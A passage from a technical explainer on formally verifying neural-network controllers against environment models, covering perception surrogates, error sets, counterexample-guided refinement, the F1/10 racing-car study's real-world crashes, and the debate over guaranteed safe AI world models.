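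On the colour version, the procedure resolved almost 82% of the cells. It had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells. For this version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention-based network for estimating distance with a convolutional one, which is easier to verify. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with a full-size attention network, although the attention network's average distance error was less than half as large.

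The query also lets the solver choose a new sun altitude at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead in 0.05 seconds. This is sound but unnecessarily loose. One variable shared across all steps would match the training runs, in which the sun stays still.

### Does the surrogate cover the camera?

A surrogate covers the camera if, for every state x and every image o that the camera can record in that state, some z in Z gives g(x, z) = o. The surrogates above almost certainly do not cover the camera. A colour image in the braking benchmark has 3,072 numbers. For a fixed state, varying the sun's altitude traces a single curve through the space of all such images, and noise in one pixel is enough to move an image off that curve. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their generator is unlikely to reproduce even its training images exactly.

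A weaker condition is enough for a sound proof. The transition relation links states to states, so the images themselves need not match. For every real image o, some z in Z must lead the policy to the same action:

N(g(x, z)) = N(o)

Pixel errors that do not affect the action are then harmless. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* that pixel differences can mislead, and they judge a model by how much it changes the estimated state or the control output.

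Nobody has proved this weaker condition for these surrogates either, because it still covers every image the camera could record. Cai and colleagues write that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated frames. The bounds are sound for the surrogate, apart from possible floating-point errors in the bounding software. One version of the paper by Geng and colleagues adds a statistical bound on the mismatch, but the latest version leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

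The main evidence for these surrogates is their measured error. Katz and colleagues compute the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. These distances cannot reveal conditions missing from the training set, which covers a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Held-out frames are a better test, but the average error over them does not bound the worst-case error.

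Suppose the delivery robot estimates its position from a camera image, with an error e, so that u = −(x + e). In a test of 1,000 images, the error is 0.05 metres for 999 of them and 1.5 metres for one with glare. The average error is still about 0.05 metres. But if the robot is 0.8 metres to the right of the middle and the glare makes it appear 0.7 metres to the left, the policy moves it another 0.35 metres to the right. It ends up 1.15 metres from the middle, off the path, without any push.

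Glare is also hard for a generator to reproduce. Waite and colleagues point out that neural networks are continuous functions, so they can capture a sudden change only by producing the values in between. Instead, they start from a known model of clean measurements and train a classifier to predict which pixels the noise will replace, or which laser readings in the case of a small racing car.

### Bounding the perception error instead

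Another approach leaves images out of the query. Many vision systems first estimate the state and then act on the estimate. The query can represent the estimate as

x̂ = x + e,  e in E

where E is a perception error set. For the delivery robot, this gives x' = 0.5x − 0.5e + w. With pushes of up to 0.4 metres, the robot stays on the path as long as |e| is at most 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1. Lin and colleagues note that a large enough E can cover any perception error. The problem is to justify its size.

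Geometry can do this in simple scenes. Suppose the edge of the path is 10 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels. Moving the robot sideways by one metre shifts the edge in the image by 500/10 = 50 pixels, so rounding to the nearest pixel causes an error of at most 0.01 metres. This bound assumes that the software identifies the edge correctly and that the distance is known. Geng and colleagues regard such methods as limited to highly structured settings, such as lane keeping and landing.

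Error sets can also come from data. Lin and colleagues measured the errors of a taxiing network on simulated test images and chose E to contain a given share of them. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds when E covered 99.68% of the errors, but not when it covered 99.7%. The proof leaves out about one error in 300. At one image per second, a 20-second run would have about a 6% chance of including such an error if errors were independent.

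Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, work in the opposite direction by computing the largest set of estimates that keeps the system safe, then measuring how often the real estimates fall inside it. For a simulated lane-keeping car and a farm robot, the share exceeded 90% in some conditions but was lower in others. They do not try to prove that the set contains all the perception system's estimates, because how these depend on light, road surface and other factors is not fully known.

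Later work calls such a set a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes contracts that support rigorous proofs that a car stays in its lane, but the evidence that the real perception system obeys them is empirical. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability, and used these sets to land a quadcopter safely (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*).

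An error set leaves out how the error depends on the scene. Suppose the robot's camera always overstates its distance from the middle by 30%. The policy then corrects more strongly, giving x' = 0.35x + w, and the robot is never more than 0.75 metres from the middle after a step. But the set that covers these errors, |e| ≤ 0.3, also includes errors that understate the distance. With those errors, the solver finds that the robot can reach 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 1.05 metres, which is a false alarm. Hsieh and colleagues reduce this problem by centring the set on a piecewise-linear function of the true value, which here would be 1.3x.

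A counterexample from an error set also contains no image, so engineers cannot see what might have caused the error. Some policies, including those that Geng and colleagues tested, map images directly to actions. They produce no state estimate, so engineers would have to bound the error in the action instead.

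## False counterexamples and how models are refined

An over-approximation allows behaviour that the reference model does not, so it can cause false alarms like the one from the robot's camera errors. After a SAT answer, engineers must check whether the violation can happen in the reference model. If it can't, they look for the constraint that allowed it and tighten it.

### What a failed proof can mean

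A counterexample is real if the reference model can produce the same violating trajectory, and spurious if only the encoded environment can. A proof attempt can also end without any trajectory, because the solver runs out of time or a reachable set is too loose. Sidrane and colleagues call the result inconclusive when a computed set lies partly inside a goal region, since the part outside may contain only states that the system never reaches.

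An inconclusive result does not mean that the system is probably safe. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian et al., 2022) ran the verifier Verisig 2.0 on two policies that had to steer a system into a target region. Verisig returned "unknown" for both, because the sets it computed overlapped the target but were not contained in it. Simulation then found 27 violations with one policy and 23 with the other.

Loose sets can sometimes prove a violation. Sidrane and colleagues tested a car that had to reach a goal within ten steps, and none of the computed sets touched the goal. Since the sets contain every state the car can reach, every run misses the goal.

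### Replaying a counterexample

To replay a counterexample, the engineer runs the reference model with the real policy, using the solver's initial state and disturbances, and compares the resulting trajectory with the solver's step by step. Using the original policy file also exposes any difference between the real network and the copy in the query.

The replay reuses only some of the solver's choices. A push on the delivery robot is a real unknown, so the replay keeps the value the solver chose. The variable that stands for sin θ or for an Euler remainder exists only because the query is approximate, so the replay computes its true value instead.

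Suppose that a small boat enters a harbour at a speed x of up to 1 m/s. At each step, water resistance reduces the speed by x² and the policy adds 0.5·ReLU(x), so

x' = 1.5x − x²

The boat must be travelling at no more than 0.6 m/s one step later. With the one-piece enclosure of x² given earlier, the query is

```
0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
x₀ − 0.25 ≤ v₀ ≤ x₀
x₁ = 1.5x₀ − v₀
x₁ > 0.6
```

The solver can return x₀ = 1, v₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.75. The replay uses the exact square of x₀, which is 1, and gives x₁ = 0.5. The trajectories diverge at the first step because v₀ is 0.25 too low. The counterexample is spurious because the lower bound on v₀ is too loose.

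With two pieces, the lower bound is 0.5x₀ − 0.0625 for speeds up to 0.5 and 1.5x₀ − 0.5625 above that. x₁ is then at most x₀ + 0.0625 in the first case and at most 0.5625 in the second. Neither exceeds 0.5625, so the answer is UNSAT. The repair adds no cases for the solver, because both lower lines stay below the curve on the whole interval. The new speed is also between 0 and 1, so the same calculation holds at every later step.

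A spurious trajectory does not prove that the property holds. If the limit were 0.55 m/s, the solver could return the same counterexample, and the replay would again end safely at 0.5 m/s. But a boat that enters at 0.75 m/s actually reaches 0.5625 m/s, which exceeds that limit.

In longer runs, the first difference between the trajectories can hide later ones because the two models are in different states from then on. An engineer can find every loose constraint by restarting the reference model from the solver's state at each step and comparing only the next state.

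### Replaying a whole set of states

Some verifiers divide the states into cells and return a path of cells instead of one trajectory. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how to replay such a path. Let C₀, C₁, … be the cells on the path and f the equation of motion. Then

R₀ = C₀,  Rₖ = Cₖ ∩ f(Rₖ₋₁)

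where ∩ means the states that two sets have in common. Rₖ contains the states in cell Cₖ that the system can reach by following the path. If some Rₖ is empty, the path is spurious.

In still air, the delivery robot moves from x to 0.5x. Suppose the path goes from the cell [0.9, 1] to [0.25, 0.5] and then to [0.1, 0.2]. Each move is possible from some state in its cell, but a robot that starts in the first cell can reach only the part of the second cell between 0.45 and 0.5. Its next position is between 0.225 and 0.25, so R₂ is empty.

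Splitting the middle cell at 0.42 removes the path, because the first cell leads only to the upper part, and the upper part does not lead to [0.1, 0.2]. (Peper and colleagues describe splitting the cell where the empty set appears. In this example that would be the third cell, which would leave the false path in place.)

Cells also cause false alarms about whether the robot reaches its goal. From the cell [0.4, 1], the robot moves to a position between 0.2 and 0.5, which may still be in the cell. The model therefore includes a run that stays in this cell forever, although the real robot leaves within two steps. Peper and colleagues remove such a loop after proving that every state leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps.

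### When replay is difficult

A counterexample is simple to replay when the query and the reference model have the same unknowns. Aurora's query lets the solver choose delay and loss statistics directly, while a network simulator calculates them from the link's capacity, its queue and the other traffic. To replay a counterexample, an engineer has to find simulator settings that produce those statistics. If a search finds none, the counterexample may be spurious or the search may have missed the right settings. A perception surrogate has a similar problem, because there may be no way to make the camera record the image the solver used.

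A random simulator has to use the solver's disturbances in place of its own random draws. Repeated random runs are a poor substitute because they can miss real violations. With independent pushes of up to 0.6 metres, the delivery robot leaves the path within two steps in about one run in 2,300, so 1,000 random runs would miss this violation about 65% of the time. Peper and colleagues note that a transition missing from a sample may be impossible or merely rare.

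### The refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) turns these steps into an algorithm, which Peper and colleagues trace to software verification:

1. Solve the query. If the answer is UNSAT, stop, because the property holds.
2. Replay the counterexample. If it reaches a bad state in the reference model, stop, because the violation is real.
3. Find the first step at which the trajectories part and the constraint that allowed the difference.
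4. Tighten that constraint without excluding anything the reference model can do.
5. Return to step 1.

The fourth step keeps the loop sound. Let R be the reference model's transition relation, T the encoded one and S a new constraint. If every step that satisfies R also satisfies both T and S, then it satisfies "T and S", so the tightened model is still an over-approximation. The right repair depends on the cause of the false alarm:

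| Cause | Repair | Why the model stays sound |
|---|---|---|
| An enclosure is too loose | Use more linear pieces | The new bounds still contain the function |
| A region is too wide | Split it and solve each part | The parts cover the region, and all of them must be UNSAT |
| The solver varies linked features separately | Add the link between them | The reference model obeys the link at every step |
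| A constant unknown changes from step to step | Share one variable across the steps | The reference model keeps the unknown constant during a run |

Eliyahu and colleagues left the rule for stored video out of Pensieve's query. Adding that rule, including the maximum amount the player can store, would remove the runs in which the amount of stored video shrinks on a fast connection. Similarly, a shared capacity variable removes the false loss of four megabits in the earlier example.

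Simply forbidding the counterexample is not a sound repair. In the boat query, adding the constraint x₀ ≤ 0.99 would exclude the trajectory with x₀ = 1, but it would also exclude a speed at which the boat can actually enter.

### Choosing what to tighten

A query can contain thousands of loose constraints, and the one with the widest range does not always cause the false counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example with two ReLUs. The first has an input between −2 and 18, and the second between −4 and 4. A verifier that splits the widest range would choose the first. But if their inputs in the counterexample are 8 and 0, the linear upper bound on the first output is 9, when the true output is 8. The bound on the second is 2, when the true output is 0, so the second neuron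 has the larger error at the counterexample.

Their method tests each candidate on the real network. If it is spurious, the method splits a neuron whose error at that point helps cause the violation. Finding the candidate takes almost no extra time, because the verifier has already computed a linear lower bound on the safety margin, and a linear function on a box is smallest at a corner. On image classifiers, the method reduced the number of subproblems and the running time. These tests involved single decisions, but the same idea applies to an enclosure in a multi-step query. In the boat example, the one-piece lower bound is exact at 0.5 m/s and has its largest errors at 0 and 1, so the counterexample at x₀ = 1 shows where to add a piece.

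A verifier can also refine a simplified policy. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* describes replacing a network with a smaller over-approximation, then making the over-approximation larger and more precise after each spurious result. The state splits that Akinwande and colleagues use in CLIPPER serve the same purpose for the environment.

### Refining only near an obstacle

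*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) presents CARV, an algorithm based on the observation that a loose reachable set is a problem only if it touches a bad state. CARV computes a quick concrete box at each step. When a box touches an obstacle, CARV recomputes it symbolically from an earlier set. It first tries earlier sets that it has already refined. If that fails, it goes back to the start and builds a chain of symbolic sets, each covering a limited number of steps. Every set still contains all the states the system can reach, so the result is sound.

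CARV was tested on a mass moving along a line and on a wheeled robot that had to avoid two round obstacles. The policies were small ReLU networks, and the equations of motion included no disturbances.

| Method | Moving mass, 30 steps | Wheeled robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the initial states | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Symbolic sets only | 29.4 s | Out of memory |
| Symbolic sets on a fixed schedule | 1.8 s, not proved | 9.7 s, not proved |
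| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the wheeled robot, splitting required 648 initial regions and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. CARV used only quickly computed boxes until step 35, when one touched the second obstacle.

The fixed schedule, Sidrane and colleagues' alternating approach, failed here with symbolic blocks of ten steps but succeeded with blocks of eight. CARV was less sensitive to block length and succeeded with every tested limit from eight to 24 steps. It also solved harder problems, succeeding when the obstacles' radii were increased by 0.29, whereas the fixed schedule failed with an increase of just 0.002. The limit for any method that uses boxes was 0.33.

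CARV has no replay step. If a refined set still touches an obstacle, CARV reports failure without a trajectory, so the engineer doesn't know whether the violation is real.

### Refining the model and the policy together

Trainify, a tool by Jin and colleagues, changes the policy as well as the model. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. The policy chooses the same action everywhere in a box, so the verifier can treat the action as a constant there.

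For each box, Trainify computes a range that contains every next state and adds a transition to every box that this range overlaps. One example is a car that must climb a hill, with a position between 0 and 0.2, a speed between 0 and 0.02 and an action of 0.001. Its next position is between 0 and 0.22 and its next speed between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The published example gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the speed, which would leave out some real successors.)

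A model checker then searches the finite set of boxes for a violation. If it finds one, Trainify splits the boxes where the property fails, trains the policy again on the finer boxes and repeats the check. Trainify splits only the variables that the property mentions. For the goal of reaching the hilltop, it halves the position range and leaves the speed range unchanged. This keeps the number of boxes from growing rapidly, but it can't remove imprecision that comes from the speed.

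Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that a replay would have to start from the exact initial state, which a box does not identify. Skipping the check adds rounds of training, but this is less of a problem than in ordinary verification because splitting a box can also help when the violation is real. After the split, the policy can learn a different action for each half.

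Jin and colleagues compared 16 combinations of policy and property across six control tasks. Trainify proved the property in all 16, and simulation found no violations. For conventionally trained policies, Verisig proved the property in eight cases, was inconclusive in two and did not support the properties in the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the eight unproved cases.

Trainify's checking time depends little on the size of the network. For the hill-climbing goal, checking took 27 seconds per round with 16 neurons in each layer and 29 seconds with 200. Verisig took 46 and 3,709 seconds on the conventional policies. However, Trainify proves the goal only for the policy it trained, so it can't verify an existing policy that takes exact states as input.

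### Termination and cost

A refinement loop may never end if the reference model exactly reaches the safety limit, because even a tiny gap between the enclosure and the model can keep producing false counterexamples. If the model stays below the limit by a small margin, a fine enough enclosure will prove it safe over a fixed horizon. For a smooth curve, a margin 100 times smaller requires about ten times as many pieces.

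Adding pieces to the enclosures cannot remove false counterexamples caused by a missing constraint between steps. If the query uses a separate variable for a constant capacity in each step and does not require these variables to be equal, the solver can assign the capacity a different value in each step, however precise the enclosures are. A refinement loop that can only add pieces or split regions would then run forever.

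Splitting also takes a lot of computation. Cutting the range of every state variable in half creates 64 regions with six variables and 4,096 with 12. Practical tools therefore limit the number of refinements, and a loop that reaches the limit ends with an inconclusive result. Failed runs can take longer than successful ones. With symbolic blocks limited to six or seven steps, CARV failed on the wheeled robot and took longer than in its successful runs because it refined as much as it could before giving up.

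### Refining towards the simulator

Replay checks a counterexample against the reference model, not the deployed system. A trajectory that is impossible in the simulator may be possible in deployment, so refining the model to exclude it can hide a failure that the engineers needed to know about.

In the boat example, the spurious trajectory went from 1 m/s to 0.75 m/s. If the real boat has a quarter less resistance than the reference model, it moves according to x' = 1.5x − 0.75x² and follows this trajectory. It would then break the speed limit, even though the two-piece proof is correct for the reference model.

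Keeping the loose enclosure would not have been a reliable safeguard. At two-thirds of a metre per second, the real boat's resistance is 0.333, which is below the one-piece enclosure's minimum of 0.417. Engineers who are unsure about the resistance should make it an explicit unknown r, with 0.75v ≤ r ≤ v. The violation at 1 m/s then remains no matter how many pieces the enclosure of v has.

Using more pieces and sound splits removes only behaviour that contradicts the reference equations, but the other repairs can add assumptions about the world. A shared capacity excludes every run in which the capacity falls, and a narrower disturbance set excludes every larger push. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator never produces a push above 0.4 metres, and the solver finds a violation with two pushes of 0.6 metres. Limiting W to pushes of at most 0.4 metres gives UNSAT, but if real gusts can push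 the robot 0.6 metres, the discarded counterexample was a correct warning. The same can happen when engineers refine a model of Internet traffic to match an emulator more closely.

Removing transitions that never appear in simulation is even riskier. In an example by Peper and colleagues, after sampling 10,000 moves of a simulated vehicle, one can be 95% confident only that the unseen transitions have a total probability below 10%. This bound assumes that states are sampled uniformly, but a policy may spend most of its time in the states where the unseen transitions occur.

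When it is safe, engineers can try a suspicious counterexample on the real system before removing it from the model. In the earlier robot navigation example, a solver found endless loops, and the real robot later followed some of them.

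## How a wrong environment model voids a proof

A proof covers the real system only if the reference model includes everything that system does. One way to test this is to prove that a policy is safe, run it on a physical machine and count the failures. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this in *Case Study* with the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car.

### The racing car and its model

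The car drives at constant throttle through hallways joined by 90-degree right turns. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. The policy receives these distances and outputs a steering angle δ between −15 and 15 degrees.

Ivanov and colleagues described the motion with a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Its state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. With the constants they measured, the equations are

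```
dx/dt = v cos θ
dy/dt = v sin θ
dv/dt = 1.633(2.4 − v)
dθ/dt = (v/0.45) tan δ
```

so the speed settles at 2.4 m/s. The full model also has a slip angle, the difference between where the car points and where it moves. They set this angle to zero because most verification tools do not support the inverse tangent that defines it, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy. By their own formula, however, the angle reaches 7.6 degrees at full steering, and the simplified equations contain no error term to cover it.

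The LiDAR model computes each reading from geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray points at an angle a from the shortest line to it, the reading is d/cos a. Near a turn, a ray can hit any of four walls, each with its own formula. Readings from rays that run almost parallel to a wall are sensitive to the car's heading. With a wall one metre away, turning the car by one degree can change a reading at 75 degrees from 3.86 to 4.13 metres, while the reading from a ray pointing straight at the wall changes by only 0.15 millimetres. The model assumes that every ray returns the true distance, up to a limit of 5 metres.

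The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. The property to verify is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during the next 7 seconds, enough time for one turn and 70 steering decisions. Ivanov and colleagues checked this with Verisig, which encloses the combined motion of car and network in Taylor models. They divided the starting range into intervals of 0.5 centimetres or less and verified each one separately.

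A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. The main experiments used 21 rays and 12 policies, six trained with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3. Verisig proved seven of the 12 safe. Analyzing the network took about 10% of the verification time. The rest went to the environment, partly because Verisig must follow several cases whenever a ray might hit more than one wall.

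### What the real car did

Each policy then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, and ten more times after Ivanov and colleagues had covered most of the reflective surfaces. The car avoided a collision in only 76 of the 120 runs with the surfaces uncovered, compared with 109 of the 120 with most of them covered.

| Verisig's result | Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
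|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm intervals | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm intervals | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not proved | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When the surfaces were covered, policies with a proof did no better than those without one, with 91% of runs safe against 90%. The standard for the real runs was also lower than for the proofs, because a run counted as safe even if the car came within 0.3 metres of a wall, provided it did not hit it. The seven policies with a proof still had 29 collisions, each of which shows that at least one premise of the argument was false.

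The training algorithm made a bigger difference. Uncovering the surfaces reduced the number of safe runs out of 60 from 55 to 54 for the TD3 policies and from 54 to 22 for the DDPG policies. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a policy that needs smaller intervals may be more sensitive to its inputs. Consistent with this, the two DDPG policies with proofs almost always crashed in the unmodified hallway.

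Faulty LiDAR readings caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR registers no obstacle in that direction, so the policy receives a scan with a gap in the wall. To reproduce this, Ivanov and colleagues simulated four of the policies with five rays missing at random near the turn. The policies were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. On the real car with uncovered surfaces, the same four had been safe in zero, four, nine and nine runs out of ten.

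A query could include these faults by letting the solver replace any reading with the 5-metre maximum. With 21 rays and 70 decisions, this adds 1,470 yes-or-no choices. The model would then cover the missing rays, but none of those four policies could pass, because they have already crashed in simulation. Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a policy that tolerates the faults.

### Learning the faults from data

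Waite and colleagues later used 115 trajectories from these experiments to train the classifier of faulty laser readings described earlier. They labelled a reading as faulty if it differed from the ideal distance by more than a threshold. The recordings did not include the car's true position, so they estimated it with the original bicycle and LiDAR models, whose errors could affect the labels. The classifier also predicts only one pattern of faults for each position and heading, so it cannot represent a ray that fails on one run but works on the next at the same position and heading.

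Waite and colleagues had little data, so they trained on all of it and kept no test set. The model version they used for verification predicted the faults in a whole scan correctly 87% of the time. On average, the policy steered almost the same way with modelled scans as with real ones, but the difference sometimes reached the full 30 degrees. At top speed, an error of that size lasting one 0.1-second step turns the car 16 degrees away from its predicted heading.

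The model was also too optimistic about the worst policy they tested. That policy had crashed in all ten real runs, but the model gave it a 29% chance of driving safely. If that figure were right, ten crashes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. (Waite and colleagues describe the four policies in this comparison as already verified, but Verisig had not finished on two of them in the original study, including this one.)

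They then added a second network that filters out the faults, and proved that with this filter, one of the TD3 policies gets safely around the turn. They reported no new runs of the real car.

### How a small error grows

A missing LiDAR ray is a large, sudden error, but an error too small to notice in one step can also void a proof if it accumulates. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most ε in any state, and two runs of the model that differ by e now differ by at most L·e one step later. L describes the sensitivity of the whole loop, including the policy.

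Let eₜ be the distance between the real state and the modelled state at step t. In one step, the existing distance grows to at most L·eₜ, and the model's own error adds at most ε:

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε

If the two start together, e₀ = 0, and repeating this T times gives

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1, the sum is simply εT. The table shows the limit for an error of one centimetre per step.

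| Sensitivity L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m |

The delivery robot has L = 0.5, because its policy halves any deviation at each step. One centimetre of error per step therefore never moves it more than two centimetres from its predicted position.

A safety margin can account for the error if the query counts every state within eₜ of a bad state as bad. An UNSAT answer then also holds for the real system. With L = 0.9, a margin of 0.1 metres is enough for any horizon. With L = 1.1, a 50-step proof needs a margin of 11.6 metres, which is useless on a path two metres wide. To keep the margin at 0.1 metres, the engineers would have to reduce the error to less than a tenth of a millimetre per step or shorten the horizon to seven steps.

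They can instead add an unknown error of up to ε to the motion at every step, as with the Euler remainder. This never needs more room than the margin and often needs less, because L describes the most sensitive part of the state space, while the solver uses the actual equations at each state. But if the loop amplifies every deviation by a factor of 1.1, the solver will find the same growth.

### Which premise fails

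Errors in the motion and missing sensor readings both put the deployed system outside the reference model. Other mistakes break other premises.

| What goes wrong | Example | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out a behaviour | LiDAR rays that miss a shiny wall | The deployed system lies within the reference model |
| A bound is too tight | Gusts of 0.6 metres when the model stops at 0.4 | The deployed system lies within the reference model |
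| The environment adapts to the policy | Drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars | The deployed system lies within the reference model |
| The engineers verify a changed policy | Aurora, retrained with ReLUs | The query contains the deployed network |
| The system starts somewhere unexpected | A racing car that is already at top speed | The query covers every initial state |

If the simulator includes a behaviour or a larger bound and only the query omits it, the false premise is that the encoded environment contains the reference model.

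A property's definition can also contain a tight bound that is easy to miss. In their proof that Aurora does not get stuck at one sending rate, Eliyahu and colleagues defined "excellent" network conditions to mean, among other things, that every recent delay is within 1% of the lowest so far. They call their choice of such constants fairly ad hoc. The proof does not cover a link whose delay varies by 2%, although most users would consider that link excellent.

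Adaptation is harder to anticipate because the model may be correct until the policy is deployed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around automated vehicles once they are used to them. Suppose drivers in the recorded data always leave at least 15 metres when they merge in front of another car, and engineers use this limit to verify a braking policy. If drivers learn that automated cars always brake, some may merge at 8 metres. No data from before deployment would show this. A set that includes every possible response avoids the problem. Aurora's encoding does this for delay and loss statistics, so it covers other senders that change their behaviour in response to Aurora.

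Eliyahu and colleagues changed Pensieve and DeepRM as well as Aurora. The original versions of both output a probability for each choice, while the verified versions always take the choice with the highest score. The softmax function gives every choice a positive probability, so if the original Pensieve draws its choice at random, it can pick a high video quality on a slow connection even when the verified version never would. Eliyahu and colleagues warn that the violations they found concern variants of the three systems, and that some of the original systems have manual rules that override the network; both caveats also apply to their proofs.

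The initial states limit the racing car's proof to one turn. The car starts slowly, reaches top speed before the turn and finishes around the middle of the next hallway. It therefore approaches the second turn much faster than it started, which puts it outside the verified initial states. To cover a whole lap, the engineers would have to verify each turn from every state in which the car can finish the previous one.

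All five mistakes can lead to false confidence, the term Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* for when a simulator is more benign than reality and fails to expose real failures. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, and only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. They conclude that reducing one difference between a simulator and reality does not show that tests in both would give the same verdict. In the F1/10 study, the modelled hallway had the right dimensions and the LiDAR model was fairly accurate when no reflections occurred, but a few missing rays still changed the outcome.

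### The dispute over verified world models

AI safety researchers disagree about whether this kind of proof could ever cover AI systems that act in the open world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should cover all future effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

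They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
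| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

People are too complex to model both accurately and transparently. One proposal is to use a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that covers each one, much like the disturbance sets described earlier.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the F1/10 study as a case in which engineers could build an adequate world model by hand because the environment was known or controllable. The crashes show that the model's adequacy depended heavily on controlling the environment. The model worked much better after Ivanov and colleagues covered the shiny surfaces, changing the hallway to fit the model.

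Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any formal guarantee about the world will apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of it. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that the onboard software would run correctly but had no proof about the landing itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, similarly argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

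Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, and one of their three replies is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, this lower bound is only 60.5% over 50 steps, and raising it to 99% would need an ε of about 0.0002. Someone would also have to justify the value of ε, and if the model omits an unknown fault, as the LiDAR model did, its designers have no obvious way to estimate it.

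Their second reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this ability does not show that a sound model is possible, because the system only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can choose one whose results are easy to predict. A sound model must cover everything that could follow from any action the system might take.

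The third reply is more convincing: every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build one, but the assumptions can still be false.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. Likewise, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none lets the virus in, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since over-approximations usually rule out some safe cases. Ammann accepts that a full defence built on such tests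 is beyond current capabilities, and limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, which excludes chatbots.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful, sound over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a working demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. A defender replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British government research agency, was funding projects to test it. Hatfield-Dodds also objected that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong.

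Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would avoid many modelling problems by designing systems that are easy to verify. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that is not on an approved list. The proof would then concern only the machine, and the experts who write the list would judge which sequences are safe. This works when a system has a narrow set of permitted actions. A commenter on Dickson's post describes a harder case, in which a program's ordinary requests trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. A proof could rule this out only if the world model included that bug.

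Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life. Other commenters reply that engineers cannot derive most of their models from those laws, and instead rely on measurements and on approximations that suit one application. The F1/10 study supports their view, because its LiDAR model left out the reflection of light from shiny surfaces even though that reflection is well understood.

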